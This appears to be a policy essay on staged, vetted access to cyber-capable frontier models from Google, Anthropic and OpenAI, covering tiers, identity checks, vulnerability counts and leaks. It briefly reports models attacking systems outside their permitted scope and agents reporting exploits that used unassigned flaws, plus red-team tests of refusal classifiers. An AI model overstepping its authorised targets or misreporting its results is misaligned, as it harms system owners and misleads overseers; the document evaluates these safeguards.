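Early users may gain a commercial advantage. CNA reports that early testers of Argon included Deloitte, LexisNexis, Ambience Healthcare and Isomorphic Labs. None of them mainly defends networks, and Google's parent company owns Isomorphic. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* lists Accenture, CrowdStrike, Snowflake and Wiz among the Fairwind partners. These firms have a better claim to be defenders, but they also have competitors, and Google owns Wiz.

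Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and the programme's page tells those that aren't customers to sign up. A hospital that buys its computing elsewhere therefore has to become a Google Cloud customer as well as pass a security check. Flynn replies that any Google Cloud customer can use the company's code-repair agent with publicly available models, which helps customers but doesn't answer the complaint. I have seen no estimate of what two weeks' lead is worth to a consulting firm or a security vendor, and it may not be worth much.

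As a partial remedy, the Stanford survey proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, whereas Google chose its own partners. A board would probably pick a wider range of users than the developer would, and outside auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

Rival models are a harder problem for staged release, because a delay withholds only capabilities people can't get elsewhere. When Carbon went into preview, it led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 88.2% to 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro, and by 54.8% to 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw. Google tested Carbon without guardrails, so these figures measure its skill rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. Still, they suggest the preview held back a modest advantage in finding flaws and a larger one in exploiting them.

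Competition also shortens the delay. CNA describes Argon's release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of setbacks. Neon had replaced Argon by 18 November, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. That was 49 days after Argon's announcement, and the limited preview took up 13 of those days. GPT-2's delay was five times as long as Argon's entire time as a current model.

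A stage can also end without the developer's consent. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### How much a short preview can reveal

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that there is no standard length for a stage, but that serious research on a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A stage may also include nobody who will misuse the model. If one account in a thousand belongs to such a person, a developer that watches 650 ordinary accounts has a 48% chance of having at least one among them. Vetting is supposed to lower that chance, and if it cuts the rate to one in ten thousand, the chance falls to about 6%. Google's partners are organisations with many employees, so the real numbers are different. But a preview among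 vetted users will probably show no misuse, whether or not the public release goes badly.

GPT-2 had the opposite problem, because its early users were the general public, including attackers, but they had a weaker model. In both cases, the developer had to guess what would happen once the public had the strong model, based either on the public's use of a weak one or on trusted people's use of the strong one.

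Another limitation of Argon's preview was that the defenders couldn't report how often the cyber guardrails got in their way, because their version had none. Their requests may still have been useful, since Google could run the guardrails on them afterwards and count how much honest work would have been blocked. Trusted defenders are well suited to measuring these false positives, but not missed attacks, unless Google asks them to attempt attacks.

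OpenAI and its partners at least published measurements made during the delay, such as the credibility scores and the detection rate. For Gemini 4, the public figures are mostly benchmark results, which Google could have produced without a preview. It would be more useful to know how many flaws the partners fixed before each general release and how Google changed the guardrails during the thirteen days.

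## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the vetted access that followed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Unlike Google with Gemini 4, Anthropic has published how many flaws early users found and how many have since been fixed.

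### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in security directly to its strength in coding, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the flaws in it. Anthropic therefore couldn't offer the coding skill to everyone without a way to block hacking.

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

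Claude Mythos Preview was also far better than Opus 4.6 at turning flaws into attacks. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie in Schneier on Security, notes that the model produced 181 usable attacks from flaws it had found in Firefox, while Opus 4.6 produced two. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

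Anthropic wanted to release models of this class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to try new safeguards first on a weaker Opus model. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without protections. Glasswing's purpose was to get important software repaired before then. (A week after that prediction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose hacking skills it blocks, to the public.)

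### Who received it, and on what terms

The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected the work to include penetration testing.

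Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It first held partners to tighter confidentiality rules, then let them share findings with other firms, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

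On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

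That criterion favours organisations whose code many others run. This is a sensible way to share out a scarce model, since one patch from a large vendor can protect all its customers, but a town's water company could hardly qualify. Even after the expansion, Glasswing had only about 200 members, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

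### Many flaws found, few patched

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's first update, reports that by 22 May partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 400 of that severity and 1,600 less severe bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

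Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had patched. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update.

Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

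Anthropic's public dashboard gave these figures for open-source flaws of every severity on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, or one in 60 of the candidates.

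The partners' own totals are larger and harder to check. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have so far received a high or critical rating. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 released patches, equal to about 7% of the combined total.

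ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that these figures come from only 33 survey reports and that organisations classified their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. There are about 200 partners, roughly six times the number of reports, so the estimate is reasonable if the partners that didn't answer found nearly as much as those that did. They may have found less, since partners with few findings have less reason to fill in a survey.

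Nearly five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard of open-source totals with its ledger of individual findings. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In May, the outside firms had also downgraded or rejected many of Claude's ratings. Counts of serious flaws that rely on Claude's own ratings should probably be reduced by around two-fifths.

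The withdrawals made Garrity doubt Anthropic's figure that 91.4% of findings proved to be real. The withdrawals and the figure may be compatible, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

Patching is slow mainly because people have to do so much of the work. A reviewer reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks that nobody has fixed it already and writes a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then designs a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. According to Anthropic, a security tool running the public model Opus 4.7 helped business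 customers patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Between Garrity's check and 2 November, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by about 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the reports they already have, although some reports will prove wrong and some fixes go unrecorded. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in 6 to 12 months. By then, an attacker with a comparable model could find many of the flaws that are still unpatched. Giving more organisations the model therefore helps only if they also have people to fix what it finds.

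In June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Was the model needed to find the flaws?

Glasswing's totals don't show how much of the result came from Mythos Preview, because partners also had a lot of free computing for the search. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, looked separately at finding flaws and exploiting them.

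For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored so close to the maximum on several benchmarks that the results hardly distinguished them.

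Epoch AI had no equally good benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the publicly recorded vulnerabilities for 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. A better model or a sharp increase in spending could explain the rise. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

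The weakest result came from curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. People and AI scanners had already searched its code heavily. Mythos Preview reported five problems there, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced than earlier tools at finding problems. There may have been little left to find, but that would mean earlier tools had already found most of curl's vulnerabilities.

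There is a good case that attackers would have gained from the model, but a weaker one that defenders needed it to find flaws. An older model with a similar budget might have found many of the same flaws, and organisations outside Glasswing could have paid for that if they had the money.

The model's skill at exploitation did help defenders in another way, because it can check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why the model raises fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms save reviewers' time, which Glasswing turned out to be short of.

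### The rebuilt Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic ran a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals outside Glasswing. It relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for people whose work Anthropic had vetted. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the scheme before October, when it had a single level of access. Approval unblocked dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but plainly malicious work stayed blocked.

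On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company's public models still block most security work. The tiers below follow the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team attacks an organisation's systems with permission, as penetration testers do.

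| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users | Security controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations whose testing teams do offensive work | Up to 75 | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks |
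| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations that need to test such systems | Up to 25 | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

The lowest tier is much easier to enter than Glasswing was. An independent researcher with a paid account shows a government photo ID and describes their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

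Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A company's own team has to name its leader, document the company's security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Smaller firms without such proof can show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference, among other things. This option partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that strict vetting shuts out small organisations. Reviews should take two weeks, but high demand has made them slower.

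Several of the controls protect against stolen access. An API key that expires after seven days, for instance, is useful to a thief for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require a login that resists fake sign-in pages and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible members store the data in cloud systems they control.

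Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models. Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access tier and need no new approval for the models they already use. Even in this tier, Anthropic bans activities such as extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic tested the safeguards by giving Opus 5.5 ten simulated attacks, five times each, under the settings for different tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%, almost the same as the 67.6%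 that ETV Bharat gives for the model with no safeguards.

The classifiers therefore greatly limit what Defense members can do, but by design they hardly limit Red Team members for this kind of attack. Protection against a dishonest Red Team member depends on the vetting, the security controls and later monitoring, which the test did not measure.

### Identity, purpose and diversion

In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed five kinds of reason an organisation might not get access. One is that Anthropic cannot confirm who the organisation is and what it does. Photo IDs, business registrations and professional accreditations mostly serve to confirm this.

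Access also depends on the purpose of the work. Anthropic built the programme for cyber defence, so organisations that mainly do other work may not qualify. Applicants must describe their security work, and company red teams must confirm that they get permission for each test. Anthropic also prohibits requests that state a malicious intent, but attackers can avoid this rule by hiding their intent.

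Two of the reasons concern the risk that the capability ends up with somebody Anthropic didn't approve. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, and whether someone could divert the capability or compel access to it. It could refuse an honest company because the company's government might force it to share. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on the capabilities or repurpose them.

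That caution overlaps with limits based on purpose, since an intelligence agency may want to break into systems without their owners' consent, and may be legally entitled to. But it doesn't exclude all military users. Tech Brew includes the Pentagon among Glasswing's participants.

The remaining consideration is the tier, since the requirements become stricter as the level of access rises.

The rules on work for clients are also meant to prevent diversion. By default, members may use the programme only for their own organisation's security. A firm that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

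Anthropic's check on purpose is the weakest of the three. Anthropic can look up a company in a public register, but it mostly has to take the applicant's word that they have permission to attack a particular system. The retained data may let Anthropic notice a false claim, though with the delays and false alarms that usually come with judging users by their conduct.

### Objections to choosing the defenders

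Critics complained from the start that Glasswing served large firms first. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic warned big companies about Mythos* objected that Anthropic had turned to a handpicked group of mostly Big Tech companies. ProMarket called the partners "a private league of corporate titans".

Schneier and Lie gave a more technical version of this complaint. Models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and operating systems, so it made sense to let the vendors of that software patch first. Hospital devices, industrial controls and regional banking software resemble that data less, so the model is less likely to find their flaws unaided. An attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the missing expertise. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted wider access for academics and specialists, and argued that fifty companies couldn't replace the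 whole research community.

Anthropic replied that repairs to widely used software also protect the organisations that depend on it. The June expansion brought in more infrastructure providers, and the October rebuild let individual researchers apply. Two days later, Anthropic announced free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to the defenders of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The objection is weaker now than it was in April, although the launch partners had a six-month lead over most of the organisations that can now apply.

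Another complaint is that a private company shouldn't decide who gets to defend themselves. Schneier and Lie stress that people who depend on a hospital or power grid suffer from Anthropic's mistakes but have no say in its decisions. They call for independent audits, compulsory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* suggests that Glasswing would be more acceptable with its own board and funding. It also quotes OpenAI, which was promoting its own vetted-access system, as wanting to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't".

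Anthropic had partly agreed in April, when it said that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the best home for this work in the medium term. The October programme is still Anthropic's own. Anthropic decides on applications for the two lower tiers and may narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations of its policies. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. In the top tier, it shares the review with the US government, which may not reassure an electricity company outside the US.

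If the model is too dangerous to release to everyone, somebody has to choose who gets it, and in April no institution was obviously ready to do that. This is a fair defence of the choice Anthropic made then, but it gets weaker the longer the company keeps the role. The demand for more information is easier to meet, and the disclosure dashboard partly meets it by now showing how often reviewers confirm the model's findings. Schneier and Lie had complained that outsiders could not judge this.

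The last objection is that access leaks through partners. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner added that each new partner made a leak more likely. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed the claim.

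Anthropic can't fully satisfy both Lindner and the critics who want wider access, because every additional member is another possible source of leaks. The tiers are a compromise in which anyone with a suitable record can apply for the more restricted version, but at most 25 people in each organisation can use the least restricted one. Anthropic can also cut off a leaked account, because members never receive the weights.

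## OpenAI's identity checks and tiers for security work

A week after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 chosen organisations, OpenAI said it would open its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI had started the programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. People who prove their identity get a model that refuses less security work, and those who pass stricter checks can use models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work.

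### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access on 5 February alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The public version refused plainly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and classifiers monitored for suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that these measures might also disrupt legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Individuals could reduce the interruptions by passing an automated identity check, and a few invited organisations could get more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited approved users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

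GPT-5.4-Cyber followed on 14 April. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) offered extra tiers to people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. Only the highest tiers got the new model, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The model refused less than GPT-5.4 and could analyse compiled programs for malware and flaws without their source code.

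In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how three levels of access handled a request to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The public GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but wouldn't run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber tested the exploit on the local server, then built a tool to run it against a live address. OpenAI was then previewing GPT-5.5-Cyber with defenders of critical infrastructure. When the full version came out in June, only about 30 partners got it, according to CyberMaterial.

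On 10 August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that a system screens requests to the company's public models, which have also learned to refuse some requests themselves. Daybreak Blue switched off the screening for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left the learned refusals in place. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less.

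For advanced work, the learned refusals mattered far more than the screening. OpenAI tested the models on requests to do things such as bypass a login or chain several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. One request was for a program that bypasses macOS password prompts and decrypts Chrome cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, but Sol refused even under Blue.

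Blue looks nearly useless by this measure. OpenAI recommends it for more ordinary work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents, but the August post gives no completion rates for those tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, who said Blue fixed a gap that had kept Hugging Face's own responders from using frontier models while they dealt with the July break-in.

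Both tiers were open to individuals and organisations, after identity checks and legal attestations. Individuals now also need a paid plan and a physical security key. They must be at least 18, and some regions are excluded.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first only to selected Red customers, and planned to offer it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* describes a test that uses known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. GPT-6 Astra, the general model from which OpenAI developed GPT-6 Cyber, refused every task under Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber solved 95% of them.

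### OpenAI's case for checking identity

In the April post, OpenAI argued that risk depends on the model, the user, the trust signals around them and their level of access. It reasoned that a general model with safeguards can therefore go to everyone, while a more permissive one requires stronger verification and a better view of how people use it. OpenAI also argued that safeguards couldn't wait until models crossed a single future threshold, because people were already getting more hacking skill out of existing models by giving them more computing time.

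OpenAI added that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. The post doesn't mention Glasswing, but readers in April could easily have compared the two approaches.

The practical half of this argument is strong. No company can interview hundreds of thousands of defenders, but it can check identity documents automatically.

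The claim about what is appropriate is harder to accept, because OpenAI still chooses the criteria. It also still picks by hand who gets its most permissive models, as it did with the vetted vendors in April and the selected Red customers in November. According to an OpenAI help page, its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants who can't find out why they failed may see little difference between objective criteria and an arbitrary decision. Anthropic has since published criteria for its own tiers, so the two programmes are more alike than they were in April.

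### What a verified identity is worth

Identity verification mainly makes users accountable and is only weak evidence of what they intend to do. A legal attestation adds a formal promise, but a determined attacker can make one too.

OpenAI seems to accept this. In May, it wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Yet in the React example, the user's approved status was enough for GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a tool to attack a live address. The user did not have to say who owned the address or prove that the owner had agreed. OpenAI may have agreed the scope of the work with the user beforehand, but the published exchange doesn't show this.

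Verification can still reduce the number of attackers who get a permissive model. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 100,000 accounts were malicious. Suppose an identity check keeps out 90 of those, along with a fifth of the honest users, who live in an excluded region or don't want to hand over their documents. That leaves ten attackers among nearly 80,000 approved accounts, compared with 100 if OpenAI gave the permissive model to everyone, but it also excludes about 20,000 honest users. The ten are likely to be among the more capable attackers, because they could forge an identity, buy one or get a job at a real security firm.

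Accountability best deters people with something to lose, such as a consultant who would risk prosecution and the end of a career by attacking a stranger's network from a verified account. It does less to deter a state hacker whose government approves of the attack, because the hacker risks little more than losing the account. OpenAI's regional limits may keep some state hackers out, though a state agency can presumably set up a company somewhere else.

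Knowing a user's name also doesn't help if somebody else is using the account, so OpenAI added the physical keys. Someone who steals the password can't log in without the key, though a thief who controls the owner's computer might still use an open session. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key won't work from any other address.

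The best argument for checking identity may be that it makes a user's conduct easier to interpret. Thousands of rapid requests are normal for a busy security testing firm, but the same requests from a payroll company would justify contacting the customer. GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards include monitoring for actions that go beyond what the user has permission to do. This monitoring comes closer to checking intent than an identity check does, provided OpenAI has reliable information about what the user is authorized to attack.

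### GPT-6 Cyber's results

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

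News accounts disagree about which OpenAI model first received each rating. SQ Magazine quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first "High" model in February. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. ITPro reported in August that OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical", but OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that rating. The company confirmed it in September, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes Its First AI Model With ‘Critical’ Hacking Abilities*. Astra therefore received the rating before GPT-6 Cyber, which some November coverage called the first Critical model. A Critical rating doesn't restrict a model to vetted users, since OpenAI offers Astra more widely with standard safeguards.

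Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that all 81 flaws were new and that Mozilla rated them high-severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. According to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*, Mozilla's bulletin for Firefox 159 credits OpenAI's researchers with several of the discoveries, so the result has some support from outside OpenAI. Claude models, including Mythos Preview, had already searched Firefox at length. Each stronger model has so far found serious flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders' head start with one model doesn't make the software safe from the next.

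The Linux results are larger, and reports of them vary. Linux is an operating system, and its kernel is the central part that controls the hardware and what each program may do. In mid-October, OpenAI had groups of AI agents search the latest kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user gain root access, which is full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the counts for most stages, and The Indian Express adds the number of flaws that were previously unknown.

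| Stage of the Linux run | Count |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Previously unknown flaws among the 948 | 588 |
| Flaws patched in the main kernel code after ten days | 61 |

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the flaws as patched in its headline, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a claim that owners had patched all of them. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* more carefully describes a run that validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them, which is different from getting the patches into Linux. Of these flaws, 61 were already patched and another 43 had patches waiting to go in, together 11% of the total. Ten days is a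 short time, and the kernel's maintainers may have fixed many more since.

An attacker must already have some access to the machine to use these flaws, so they don't let a stranger in from the internet. They would suit an intruder who has stolen an employee's login and wants full control. The run cost $1,213,430 in computing, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. A ransomware gang could afford that much per flaw, though the figure excludes the salaries of the researchers who reviewed the results. If price doesn't keep attackers from using this capability, controls on access matter more.

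OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber attacks only what it has permission to attack. Each test placed easily hacked services, such as a file store, next to the assigned target to imitate the Hugging Face incident. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked something it had no permission to attack in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the safety instructions OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations.

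The improvement is large, but The Vanguard USA, drawing on CyberScoop, notes that the model's training included a simulation of the same incident. The model might commit more violations in a less familiar situation. In an early Linux run, no agent attacked a forbidden machine, but reviewers found that 20 of the 200 exploits the agents reported as successful had used a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check.

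Good results on this test also don't protect against a dishonest customer. The customer tells the model which systems are in scope, and a model that follows instructions perfectly will attack a hospital if an approved user falsely lists it as a client. The safeguards do include limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. OpenAI refined them with Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, using a mock power plant. According to IT-Administrator, OpenAI doesn't try to block every such request, because that would hold up legitimate work.

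### Results from government defenders

European agencies have used OpenAI's models on real systems. OpenAI reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and that all four have published fixes. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that responds to attacks on EU institutions, described a review of 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. The reviewers used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, so the findings can't all be credited to Daybreak. The rate might be lower among any findings that maintainers had not assessed.

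CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. People directed the work and tested the findings on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already observed.

These numbers are small compared with those from the Linux run, but they count flaws that were fixed. They don't show how much the models sped up the agencies' work. OpenAI also says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, which measures use rather than results.

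Agencies like these are easy to identify, but what they intend to do can be less clear. In a 2026 NATO exercise called Crossed Swords, participants built AI agents for "cyber operations", and Daybreak was part of the technical setup. A military may employ network defenders and hackers in the same building, so verifying their employer won't tell them apart.

### Complaints and answers

Refusals are the most persistent complaint. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. Blue was supposed to help, and in August it removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol. But it now does less for users who want Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, which keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. Only Red members can get a version of Astra that refuses less.

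According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue members. Until then, members can use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which refuse less under Blue, and this is a reasonable stopgap if those models are capable enough for the work. The researchers' complaint is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because refusing those tasks delays defenders and hardly affects attackers.

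Customers also have good reason to worry about their data, because a security team's requests may contain its clients' secrets and working exploits for unpatched flaws. OpenAI said in April that customers who didn't let it keep their data might get less access to permissive models, because it would see less of what they were doing. It has since told Daybreak customers that they can still opt out of having their data used for training.

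OpenAI now offers Private Safety Processing for customers who want the company to retain nothing. The customer stores encrypted logs for 30 days, and automated checks look for misuse without OpenAI's staff seeing the requests or answers. This protects clients' secrets better than ordinary retention. But the most useful evidence of misuse is often ambiguous, and OpenAI's staff can't read the logs to settle a doubtful case.

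The physical key requirement also causes problems, because a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count and OpenAI doesn't accept every brand of key. A member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. The requirement is easy to justify given how often attackers steal access, and the inconvenience is small for most professionals. OpenAI had less excuse for a fault in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals' Blue access. It apologised and asked them to apply again, without promising to approve them.

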